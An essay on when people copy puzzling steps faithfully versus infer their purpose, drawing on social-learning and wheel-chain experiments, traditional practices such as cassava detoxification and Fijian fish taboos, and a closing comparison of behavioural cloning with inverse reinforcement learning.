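Research on how adults use other people's opinions mostly suggests that they give those opinions too little weight, although the puzzle-box experiments can give the impression that people copy too readily. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which adults gave other people's information too little weight and four in which they gave it too much. These counts don't show how common underweighting is, because the review left out studies that could have detected it but did not mention it. Still, researchers in three fields found it independently, without having predicted it.

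In a typical experiment, someone guesses the height of Mount Everest, sees another participant's guess, and can then revise their own. If there is no reason to think either person knows more, the best policy is to move halfway toward the other guess. Morin and colleagues list 40 experiments of this type, and in every one participants moved less than halfway in at least one condition. Paying participants for accuracy reduces this bias but does not remove it. People are much better at learning from their own results than from other people's, so a general reluctance to change their minds cannot explain the bias.

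Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020), in *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, showed 95 adults pictures of groups of animals for six seconds each and asked how many animals there were. Participants then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. Giving all four estimates equal weight would mean moving 75% of the way to the average of the other three. On average, participants moved between 28% and 42% of the way, depending on how the other estimates were spread. If a participant guessed 40 and the others averaged 80, equal weighting would give a revised estimate of 70, but a shift in the average range would give one between 51 and 57.

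Participants adjusted their estimates less when one of the three other estimates was close to their own, even though the average of the three was just as far away. Similarly, someone who thinks a step is pointless might discount everyone else if just one colleague agrees with them.

Molleman and colleagues also ran some rounds in which participants saw four other people's estimates but not the picture, and participants answered close to the average of the four. So people can combine other people's judgements, but they do it less well when they have a judgement of their own to defend. This may help to explain why adults ignore good advice in these experiments but copied useless steps at Edinburgh Zoo, where most visitors had formed no view about how to open the box before seeing it done. Copying a stranger also took only a few seconds, and the visitors couldn't partly adopt a step as they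 could an estimate.

More confident people discount advice more. Morin and colleagues point out that this is rational if they really do know more than the other person, but superior knowledge doesn't explain why they believe they know more on subjects where neither is an expert. In some experiments, participants gave too much weight to another person's opinion after researchers told them it was their own.

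Over a longer task, people also adjust how much they copy. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, Wu, Deffner and colleagues had people search for rewards among 400 blocks in the video game Minecraft. A blue splash appeared when another player found a reward. In some rounds the rewards were clustered, so another player's success was a useful clue, and in others they were scattered at random. Players could see only part of the field at once, so watching others took attention away from their own search.

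Minecraft players changed how they searched and copied based more on their own success than on what other players were doing. Those who adapted most also did best. But these players knew immediately whether a block contained a reward, and learners of opaque procedures often have no such feedback to adapt to.

### Confident and wrong

Copying when unsure does not help a learner who misunderstands a procedure but feels no doubt. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people often overrate how well they understand mechanisms, a tendency they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's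 explanation. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain.

People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. So a cook may judge fairly well whether they can follow a recipe, but less well whether they know what each step does. They need the second judgement to decide which steps to drop.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one explanation, that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. If so, the first ratings may have been reasonable answers to the easier question of how well people could use the device. They would still be a poor guide to copying, because someone who can use a zip may not know which parts it could do without.

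Watching a demonstration may make learners more likely to overestimate their understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who have observed something tend to assume they understand its mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

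None of these studies measured both confidence in causal understanding and copying. Rozenblit and Keil measured the first but didn't ask anybody to copy a procedure. Morgan and colleagues measured copying and confidence, but only confidence in judgments about apples and shapes, which people can make without understanding a mechanism. Williamson and colleagues timed the children's struggles and noted remarks such as "It's stuck", while the 2021 bottle study recorded who had failed. Both groups of researchers could only infer what the children believed about causes. Marsh and colleagues came closer by asking children how sensible a useless gesture was, but only after the children had copied it or left it out.

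The best evidence that people are more accurate when they are more confident comes from simple perceptual judgements, while the illusion of explanatory depth concerns the kind of judgement that an opaque procedure requires. To see how much this could matter, suppose a learner meets 100 procedures, each with one puzzling step, and 20 of these steps are necessary. The learner loses 100 points for dropping a necessary step and 5 points for performing any step. The learner feels sure that 60 of the steps are useless and drops them, but is unsure about the other 40 and copies them.

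| How the learner decides | Necessary steps dropped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every step | 0 | 500 |
| Drops every step | 20 | 2,000 |
| Copies when unsure, and is wrong about only one of the 60 dropped steps | 1 | 300 |
| Copies when unsure, but confidence is unrelated to understanding | 12 | 1,400 |

The last two learners copy the same number of steps, and an observer could not tell them apart by asking how confident they felt. Copying when unsure beats copying everything only if fewer than three of the 60 dropped steps are necessary.

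Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests a partial remedy, which is to make learners explain a mechanism before they simplify it. Suppose this leaves the last learner in the table unsure about 70 steps instead of 40, without teaching them which steps matter. They would then drop 30 steps, six of them necessary, and lose 950 instead of 1,400. But this helps only because one puzzling step in five is necessary. If it were one in fifty, the same drop in confidence would raise the total loss from 320 to 410, because the extra copying would add more to the loss than it prevented.

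## An experiment on improving a wheel without understanding it

A group might improve a device that none of its members understands. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi (2019) tested this with university students in Lille, who tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. Unlike the fishing-net study Derex had led earlier, this experiment also tested what participants understood.

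### The wheel and the chains

The wheel had four spokes at right angles, each with a movable weight of about 100 grams. Each weight could go in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 designs. A student chose the positions on a computer, then an experimenter set the weights and released the wheel on a sloping track about a metre long. The student then saw the wheel's average speed.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia is how strongly the wheel resists being spun, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The centre of mass affects how the wheel starts. If the weights at the top and on the downhill side are farther out than the others, the wheel tips forward and starts faster. But moving a weight outward also makes the wheel harder to spin, so a builder has to balance the two effects. One good design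 keeps every weight close to the axle except the top one.

The students worked in 14 chains of five, with five trials each. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels were fast and if the next person's first two wheels were fast. After the trials, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that the two would be equally fast. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass.

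On their last trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth averaged 145.7. The maximum was about 154, so the chains had closed nearly three quarters of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Average scores on the test of understanding hardly changed, from 4.60 out of ten for the first students to 4.47 for the fifth. Understanding may still have improved slightly, since the plausible range for the change per generation runs from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, and a gain of that size would add up to one point over a whole chain.

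### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel faster and passed it on with the two designs. Speed rose no faster than in the first set of chains, but understanding rose by an estimated 0.44 points more per generation, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.81, although these chains seem to have started with lower understanding. Derex's team did not consider this substantial evidence that passing on theories helps, which seems fair for speed but a little strict for understanding.

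Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received a correct one about inertia, 17 a correct one about the centre of mass and six a theory that covered both. The other 18 received theories that mentioned neither. Students with an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while those with a centre-of-mass theory put the top and right weights far out. Each of these two groups understood the variable in its theory better than students who had inherited no theory, but understood the other variable less well.

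A theory might have this effect by drawing attention away from the other variable, or by changing which wheels people build and therefore what they see. The researchers looked for evidence of the second explanation among students who had inherited no theory. Those who happened to build only balanced wheels understood inertia better than centre of mass, and those who built only unbalanced wheels showed the opposite. Students who built both kinds understood the two variables about equally well. Narrow exploration may therefore be enough to produce one-sided understanding. However, the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and some of the groups were small. Students who inherited a theory also inherited two designs, which probably fitted it, so the written theory may not be the only cause of the effect.

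The same thing could happen to a learner who infers the cause of a result and discards the rest of the procedure. Someone who decides that only inertia matters will keep the wheel balanced and never find out how well an unbalanced one can work. The theory is true but incomplete, and the wheels work fairly well, so the learner has little reason to doubt it. "They get stuck with a partially correct solution," Derex says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. Similarly, an apprentice who believes that garlic cures styes might spend years adjusting the amount of garlic without ever trying a longer wait.

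With only two variables, better understanding of one made up for worse understanding of the other. Derex's team expect this to be less likely for a device with many variables, such as a traditional bow. As an invented example, suppose a learner without a theory sets each variable correctly 60% of the time, and a theory raises this to 90% for one variable but lowers it to 50% for all the others. With two variables, the learner with the theory gets 1.4 right on average, compared with 1.2 without it. With ten variables, the figures are 5.4 and 6. The theory lowers the average whenever there are more than four variables.

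Derex and three of his colleagues returned to the subject with Richard McElreath in a 2025 working paper listed by the University of Toulouse Capitole. Its title states that social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by "canalizing", or channelling, what learners explore.

### How much the students were reasoning

The students in Lille changed the designs they inherited, saw the speed of each new wheel and could return to the better ones, so they were not copying blindly. They also knew the goal from the start and had to put every weight somewhere, so nobody had to infer a goal or decide whether to leave out a step. The experiment shows that people can improve a design by keeping changes that work, even if they get no better at predicting which changes will work, but it does not compare faithful copying with goal inference.

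The students' changes were not random either. The centre of mass was usually in the middle of the wheel or towards the top right, where it helps. Derex's team accept that these sensible choices sped up the improvement, but could not tell whether the students were relying on physical intuition, experience with similar objects or schooling.

Olivier Morin, who co-wrote the review of how adults use other people's information, told Scientific American that his main objection was that an imperfect understanding of technology is still an understanding, and that learners do not tinker at random. Derex and his colleagues agreed that intelligence plays some part. Boyd still thought the evidence favoured culture as more important, and pointed to an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles and had to make tools that made other tools.

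In the experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups could make more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. This only partly answers Morin, because a group can outdo an individual even if every improvement comes from somebody's reasoning. Derex and Boyd also found that reasoning played an important role in producing innovations.

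### The dispute over technical reasoning

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon put more weight on technical reasoning. This is the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and to apply what one learns to new situations. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of the team, describes their doubts about the Lille test. The answer "no difference" was always wrong, but students might reasonably have expected it to be right about a third of the time. A student choosing at random among the three answers would score 3.3 on average, while one who ignored "no difference" and guessed between the other two would score 5, so a score of 4.5 is hard to interpret.

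In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) in Lyon built their own wheel, wrote new tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. They found that understanding rose over the generations along with speed. The flat scores in Lille may therefore be partly due to the test. But the Lyon result does not show that understanding caused the improvement. People later in a chain inherited faster wheels, and they may have understood more because they had better examples to learn from.

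In a further experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022), people received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Speed and understanding still rose, and the designs became more alike over the generations. Osiurak and colleagues suggest that people use technical reasoning to reconstruct a good solution from incomplete information, keeping what seems relevant and rejecting the rest. This works well for a wheel because a learner who rejects something important can find out on the next trial.

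*Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* questions the contrast between copying and reasoning, arguing that people need causal understanding even to reproduce how someone else uses a tool. That may be true of how to hold and move the tool, but a learner could understand that much and still not know why a particular step is included.

A third version of the experiment, in Gothenburg, used a different measure of understanding. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested 90 people in 18 chains. All of them wrote theories for the next person, which the researchers scored from zero to four. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels had no clear relation to theory scores or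 wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that this test measures the wrong skill, because people practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them.

Theory scores are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because each person had read the previous person's theory and could repeat a good explanation without understanding it, much as they could copy a good wheel. Speed and theory quality both rose over the generations, so they would be correlated even if neither helped the other. The fifth person in each chain tended to write a worse theory, which Högberg and colleagues attribute to a lack of motivation, since these people knew that nobody would read it.

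Högberg and colleagues also doubt that any version of the experiment provides much evidence about how people learn to make things by hand. Their participants worked through a screen and often did not notice at first that a real wheel was in front of them.

### Taking away the causes

If understanding is hard to measure, researchers can instead change how much there is to understand. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, did this in two online experiments with 900 people in total. They gave people one of three versions of the task:

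| What people saw | How the payoff worked | What could help them |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated wheel | It followed the physics of the wheel | Knowledge of physical objects, and patterns in the payoffs |
| Four sliders | The same as for the wheel | Patterns in the payoffs |
| Four sliders | Fixed for each setting, but shuffled at random | Only keeping settings that had paid well |

In the shuffled version, moving one slider by one notch could turn the best setting into the worst, so the only reliable way to keep a good result was to copy the setting exactly.

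Payoffs rose over the generations in all three versions. In the first experiment, where a trial could pay up to 40 pence, payoffs in the shuffled version rose by about 1.3 pence per generation. Compared with the Lille result, this is better evidence that people can improve something without understanding it, because the shuffled version had nothing to understand.

People using sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial when the payoffs followed the physics of the wheel than when they were shuffled. Part of this advantage was luck, because people tend to begin with symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the weights were unequal and the goal was a slow wheel, so that symmetry no longer helped. The advantage fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. Reasoning helped people find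 a promising kind of design early but was less useful for fine adjustments later.

In both experiments, people who knew they were adjusting a wheel made more sensible first choices than people who saw only sliders, but they did no better overall. This counts against the idea that improving a device depends on a special ability to reason about physical objects. But everyone was refining an existing design, and Saral and colleagues acknowledge that inventing a new one may require more reasoning.

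### When other people supply the answers

A technique that people have improved without understanding may also be hard to adapt. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts the result of the wheel experiment but argues that people will often need to know why a technique works if the usual materials run out or they have to use an old tool for a new job.

Derex and Boyd (2018) studied a task in which people had to adapt constantly. They asked 176 students to open virtual safes by dropping four keys into four slots, in one of 24 possible orders. A hidden rule linked the colours on the keys to a symbol on the safe. Each new safe came with new keys, so solving one safe helped with the next only if the student had worked out the rule.

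Each student had 40 attempts. Some worked alone and others in groups of four. During the first 30 attempts, whenever one member of a group opened a safe, the program showed the solution to members who were still stuck on it. For the last ten attempts, everybody worked alone.

When the rule was fairly easy, group members had an estimated 99% chance of opening the safe on the thirtieth attempt, compared with 34% for students working alone. On the fortieth attempt, without help, their chances were 57% and 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Group members had opened about 18 safes each during the first 30 attempts, but only about half could state the rule at the end.

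Students working alone needed three successes to have a better-than-even chance of working out the rule. Group members needed seven while everyone was still searching, and those who later received a steady supply of answers needed 23. Derex and Boyd conclude that people put less effort into finding the rule when others gave them the answers.

With a harder rule, copying helped more than it hindered. Only three of the 40 students working alone found the rule, compared with a third of those in groups. More than a quarter of the students working alone never opened a safe, so they had no successful example to learn from. In every group where somebody found the rule, the first person to find it had already seen someone else's solution. So even a learner who wants to understand a procedure may do well to copy it first, because a working example gives them something to study.

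## Traditional practices whose users cannot explain them

People who detoxify a root or avoid certain fish may never see what the practice does for them, whereas the students in the safe experiment could see when a safe had opened. Anthropologists use such traditional practices, in which no experimenter has decided beforehand which steps matter, to argue that faithful copying can keep people alive.

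### Bitter manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root crop. Bitter varieties contain a lot of linamarin, a compound that releases cyanide when the plant's cells break. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil the root, then let it stand for about two days before making bread.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the processing of bitter cassava a standard example of an opaque tradition in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Mercier and Morin set out his argument in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* before disputing it. The steps up to boiling remove most of the cyanide, along with the bitterness and the risk of immediate sickness, so anyone would notice if a cook left them out. The final wait removes a small residue that could cause goitre or nerve damage over the years. A cook who skipped the wait would taste no bitterness and see nobody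 fall ill that week. She would probably never have seen chronic poisoning either, because the method works. Henrich concludes that people keep the wait because they trust inherited custom more than their own judgement.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that cyanide fell at each stage of the Tukanoan process. Such measurements can understate what a step contributes. For one kind of Brazilian flour, *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports 160 mg of cyanide per kilogram in the raw root, 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding removed only about 7% of the cyanide, but it ruptures the cells and brings linamarin into contact with an enzyme that breaks it down, which lets the later steps remove the cyanide.

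Mercier and Morin suspected that cooks had a simpler reason for the final wait, and asked Dufour whether it affected the taste. She replied that it gave the bread a more sourdough-like flavour and a texture people preferred, and that it took time but little effort. They acknowledge that people might have acquired this taste because their parents already made bread that way, and suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

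If the Tukanoans keep the wait for the sake of taste, the step has a purpose they can see, and the case provides little evidence about blind faith. But that purpose would still differ from the wait's effect on health. A cook who found a quicker way to make the bread sour could drop the wait without knowing that it also affected health.

### Shorter soaking in the Congo

In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied what happened when women shortened cassava processing. They compared villages in two regions of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Bandundu had outbreaks of konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses both legs, while Bas-Zaire had none.

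Women in Bandundu used to soak cassava roots for four or five nights. After a new highway opened in 1975, traders came with lorries and asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because well-soaked ones broke up on the road. Three nights became normal, and women in a hurry to sell often soaked the roots for only one or two. In dry seasons, their families often ate these roots too.

The women knew short soaking was dangerous. They had seen short-soaked roots cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, and health workers had told them about the suspected link with konzo. But they were poor, and good prices did not last. In the keep-or-drop rule, c had risen because an extra night in the pond could lose them a sale. The case is therefore evidence that omitting a step can do harm, but not that people omit steps because they can't see what the steps are for.

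In Bas-Zaire, all 20 women interviewed soaked their roots for at least four nights, and nearly all gave a minimum number of nights as one way to tell that the roots were ready. None of the 50 women in Bandundu gave a minimum; they looked for floating roots, bubbles or softness. A fixed number of nights may be harder to shorten than a soak judged by softness, but Banea and colleagues also point to differences in food and poverty. The staple in Bas-Zaire was chikwangue, a steamed paste that can be made only from soft, well-soaked roots. Cutting the soaking short would have spoiled the meal, so cooks had a reason to soak the roots fully even if they did not know that soaking removed cyanide.

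Banea and colleagues expected longer soaking and drying to leave less cyanide in the flour. They had two women process a batch of very bitter roots in three shortened ways:

| How the women prepared the roots | Soaking | Cyanide in the flour (mg per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Dried whole for four days | One night | 115 |
| Pounded into small pieces and dried for a few hours | One night | 26 |
| Pounded into small pieces and dried for a few hours | Two nights | 185 |

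The international safety limit was 10. Among the pounded roots, those soaked for an extra night retained seven times as much cyanide. This is probably because pounding speeds up the breakdown of linamarin, but the breakdown stops when the pieces dry out. Roots soaked for two nights were soft and made thin pieces that dried quickly, while the others stayed damp for longer. The totals are not an exact measure of relative danger, because most of the 185 was still linamarin, which releases cyanide in the body only if gut bacteria break it down. Still, someone who had learned that longer soaking is safer could have made a mistake by applying that principle to a shortened procedure.

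The link between konzo and shortened soaking is plausible but incomplete. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, note that most of the evidence for cyanide as the cause compares whole communities, and that no other source of cyanide is known to do similar damage. People with konzo also tend to eat too little of the protein the body needs to neutralise cyanide. According to *Determinants of cyanide exposure from cassava in a konzo-affected population*, food shortages in Tanzania led people to take shortcuts both in a village with konzo and in one without.

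Even the full traditional method is not always enough. The Tanzanian study found 36 mg per kilogram of one cyanide-releasing compound in flour from roots fermented for four nights, compared with 57 after a shorter time. Drought can also raise the amount in the roots beyond what the usual processing removes. Banea and colleagues' advice for Bandundu, "Stick to grandmother's methods", might therefore fail in a drought year.

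Many African farmers understand part of the danger of cassava. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* (Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and colleagues, 2004) reports that Malawian farmers associate bitterness with the danger of eating raw roots. According to *Making cassava flour safe using the wetting method*, village women in Mozambique switch to a more effective processing method when poisoning appears during a drought, but this is not enough to prevent konzo. Some effects are much harder to see, such as the cognitive impairment that *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes in children from affected regions, even those without konzo.

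Whether people adopt a new precaution may also depend on how visible the illness is. Researchers have taught women to wet the finished flour and spread it out so that more of the cyanide escapes. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30–40% of households in two Mozambican villages adopted this method, and fewer in a third, when rainfall was normal and there were few or no new cases. Uptake was 68–94% in Congolese villages, in a region where konzo occurred every year.

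### Maize without the alkali

Cooks in much of the Americas boil dried maize with wood ash or mineral lime, leave it to steep, then rinse and grind it. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) cites research by Solomon Katz and colleagues showing that the alkali releases niacin, a vitamin that people otherwise cannot get from maize. People who live mainly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes skin lesions, diarrhoea and dementia, and can be fatal.

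Europeans adopted maize without the alkali treatment. Pellagra appeared among poor people in Spain and Italy in the eighteenth century, and killed tens of thousands in the southern United States in the early twentieth. Many of the first Europeans to grow maize had probably never seen an American cook prepare it. Even those who had might have seen no need for the alkali, because its obvious effect is to loosen the tough skins, and Europeans already had mills for grinding grain. They could use these mills to achieve the same goal of making flour and lose the niacin without noticing.

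Cooking maize with alkali makes its niacin available to the body, and niacin cures pellagra. But people who also ate enough meat or milk were largely safe from the disease without the treatment. Treated maize also makes a dough that holds together, so Mexican cooks have a reason to use alkali apart from nutrition. Katz and colleagues compared many societies in the Americas and found that those most dependent on maize generally used alkali. This is stronger evidence than individual stories that the treatment mattered, although neighbouring societies may have learned it from one another, so they may not be independent cases.

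### Fish taboos in Fiji

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, pregnant women avoid moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Several of these can carry ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain, cause illness lasting weeks and can harm a foetus. Henrich and Henrich interviewed women in three villages and found that more than 87% reported each of the five taboos. In his book, Henrich recalls that many women could give no reason beyond custom, while others said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

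The women's yearly chance of fish poisoning was about 7% when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding. They spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women over those years. No woman could detect such an effect from her own experience, and fewer than 5% said they had learned any of the taboos that way. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and some from older women with a reputation for wisdom.

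Henrich and Henrich could not compare women who kept the taboos with women who broke them, because nearly everybody kept them. They acknowledge that something else about pregnancy or breastfeeding could have lowered the poisoning rates. The rates also don't follow the taboos closely. Poisoning was less common during breastfeeding than during pregnancy, even though many breastfeeding women go back to eating turtle and shark. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women become more resistant to the toxins after giving birth, which is possible but makes it harder to credit the taboos with the lower rate.

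Between about 13% and 37% of women also avoided foods such as octopus, pork and freshwater eel during pregnancy. Freshwater eels are not toxic, but villagers see them as similar to moray eels. Women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the majority about other foods, so they may have received unclear advice and extended the moray taboo to freshwater eels on their own. If so, they avoided a food unnecessarily because of inference, not because they copied too faithfully.

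### The Polar Inuit

In the usual account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people in a group of perhaps 200, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). They went without caribou and much other food until the 1860s, when a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make all three again.

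This suggests that people cannot build a kayak just from knowing what a finished one looks like and what it is for. It is weaker evidence that they could not have learned from an actual kayak. The explorer Knud Rasmussen recorded testimony that the survivors had buried the old people's kayaks with their owners, so the young may have lost the chance to study finished kayaks as well as the knowledge of how to make them.

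The date is also doubtful, because the naval officer John Ross met the group in 1818 and reported that they had no boats. Heavy sea ice or a shortage of wood may have contributed to the loss. But the Polar Inuit took up kayaks again once somebody showed them how to build one, which suggests they had lacked the skill more than the need.

### Lemons and limes

The Royal Navy lost an effective remedy for scurvy by changing the fruit it used. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Many doctors believed that the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are just as acidic. But the protection came from vitamin C.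 Limes contain less of it than lemons, and processing and storage destroyed much of what they had.

For years hardly anyone noticed, partly because steamships had shortened voyages. Then, in 1875–76, scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition that had carried lime juice.

The theory about acid made the switch from lemons to limes look safe, but it was probably not the main reason for it. The navy had commercial reasons to buy fruit from British colonies, and people often used "lime" and "lemon" interchangeably. The Arctic expedition is also a poor test of limes, because most of its sledge parties left the juice behind, and an official inquiry blamed the outbreak on this.

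Better evidence came in 1918, when Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London tested lemon and lime juice on animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was almost useless. Alice Henderson Smith, who searched the historical records around the same time, found that expeditions supplied with lemon juice had fared much better than those supplied with lime juice.

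Unlike the Fijian women, the navy's doctors had an explanation. It fitted everything they had seen, because the fruits that worked were all acidic. Having an explanation may have made them less careful about details it didn't cover, much as a correct but incomplete theory narrowed what people tried in the wheel study. Someone with no theory would have had less reason to assume that the two juices were equivalent, but might still have swapped them because the juices are so alike.

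### What Hadza bowyers know

Most of these cases rely on anecdotes or guesses about what the users understood. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood measured understanding directly among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt with bows they make themselves. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps (ASU News, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). They asked, for instance, whether a stronger pull or a larger gap between the string and the bow would make an arrow go faster, slower or neither.

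The men understood some of the trade-offs in bow design that engineering research has identified, but not others. The researchers found no evidence that older men knew more, or that a few experts knew much more than everyone else. Custom seemed to determine some design choices. Boys start making bows as young as three, so a competent maker can apparently have decades of practice and still have gaps in his understanding.

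The questions tested whether men could say what effect a single change would have. A bowyer who answers wrongly about the string might still adjust it by feel until the bow shoots well. Critics of the wheel study raised a similar objection, arguing that its test missed what builders had learned by building. The interviews also don't show what would happen if a man changed a feature he misunderstood, or whether the customary features improve the bow.

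*Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that hunting with a bow requires people to understand that bent wood stores energy and can drive an arrow forward. The Hadza results don't contradict this, because a man can know why a bow needs to bend without knowing how every dimension affects the arrow.

### Why these cases give no rate

Opacity can preserve harmful customs as well as useful ones. Among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, people ate parts of their dead relatives at funerals, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Some victims fell ill more than 50 years after infection, and the Fore blamed sorcery. A Fore child who copied the funeral customs had no more evidence of their harm than a Tukanoan child has of the benefits of letting manioc stand. Meyer-Rochow (2009) writes in *Food taboos* that many taboos seem to make no sense when compared across societies.

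Useful customs make better stories, so published cases can exaggerate how common they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 puzzling customs protect people from something. If researchers write about 40% of the protective customs and 2% of the rest, they will describe 20 protective customs and 19 others. About half of the published cases will be protective, although only one custom in 20 is.

Missing cases can bias the record in either direction. A group that dropped a vital step might have died out or scattered before anyone could describe what happened. Harmless omissions also tend to go unrecorded, because dropping a useless step leaves nothing to report. Field cases therefore show that people sometimes drop steps that matter, but not what share of puzzling steps matter or how often dropping one does harm.

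To estimate how many puzzling steps serve a purpose, researchers would have to list all such steps in a set of procedures before learning what any of them does, then test each one. Henrich and Henrich came close by asking about 17 foods, including many harmless ones. All five foods that most women avoided during pregnancy can be toxic, while most of the foods that only a minority avoided were safe. But the researchers had deliberately included toxic species, and the results cover one kind of custom on one island. To find out how often people mistakenly drop a useful step, researchers would also have to follow learners over time and count the steps they drop without harm.

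## Machines that copy and machines that infer a reward

It is often hard to tell why a cook or a bowyer keeps a puzzling step. Machines are easier to study because engineers write down their learning objective. Engineers usually train a machine either to copy a demonstrator's actions or to estimate the reward behind them, and a machine trained to copy can keep a puzzling step that one trained to estimate the reward would drop.

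### The two procedures

Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations as worked examples. Each example pairs an observation o, such as a camera image, with the action a that the demonstrator took. The engineer trains a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training makes the demonstrated actions as likely as possible, which means minimising

loss = −Σ log π(a | o)

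over all the examples. The loss is zero if the policy always gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1. Nothing in the formula depends on what an action achieves, so training preserves a useless step as readily as a vital one.

Inverse reinforcement learning has more stages. The engineer decides what the reward may depend on and how closely the demonstrator's behaviour follows it. An algorithm then looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Finally, a planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

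J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount rate γ sets how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of delay. The demonstrations influence the plan only through the inferred reward, so a step survives only if that reward gives the planner a reason for it.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) list three common assumptions about demonstrators. The simplest is that they always act optimally. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking it, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Under maximal causal entropy, the demonstrator seeks reward while keeping its behaviour as random as possible.

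### A technician who wipes the lens

Suppose a technician visits ten weather sensors, wipes each lens and takes a reading. Walking and reading take four minutes per sensor, and wiping takes one. She passes three forks on the way to each sensor and always takes the path that is a minute shorter. The learner's reward has two features, the number of readings taken and the time spent.

If the learner assumes that she acts optimally, it cannot explain the wiping. A wipe takes a minute and adds no reading, so it cannot be optimal under any reward that increases with readings and decreases with time spent.

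A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can treat the wipes as mistakes. The technician made 40 choices between options that differed by a minute, and she took the quicker option 30 times, once at every fork. The best-fitting reward therefore gives her a 75% chance of taking the quicker option. That chance is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is β times the value of a minute, so w is about 1.1. Because time has a positive value in this reward, the planner takes the short paths and never wipes a lens.

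Suppose the true reward is 10 points for each correct reading minus 1 point for each minute, and a reading through an unwiped lens is right only half the time. The technician scores 100 − 50 = 50 points, while the planner scores 50 − 40 = 10 on average. But the planner does better than the technician when judged by the learner's two features, because it takes the same ten readings in 40 minutes instead of 50.

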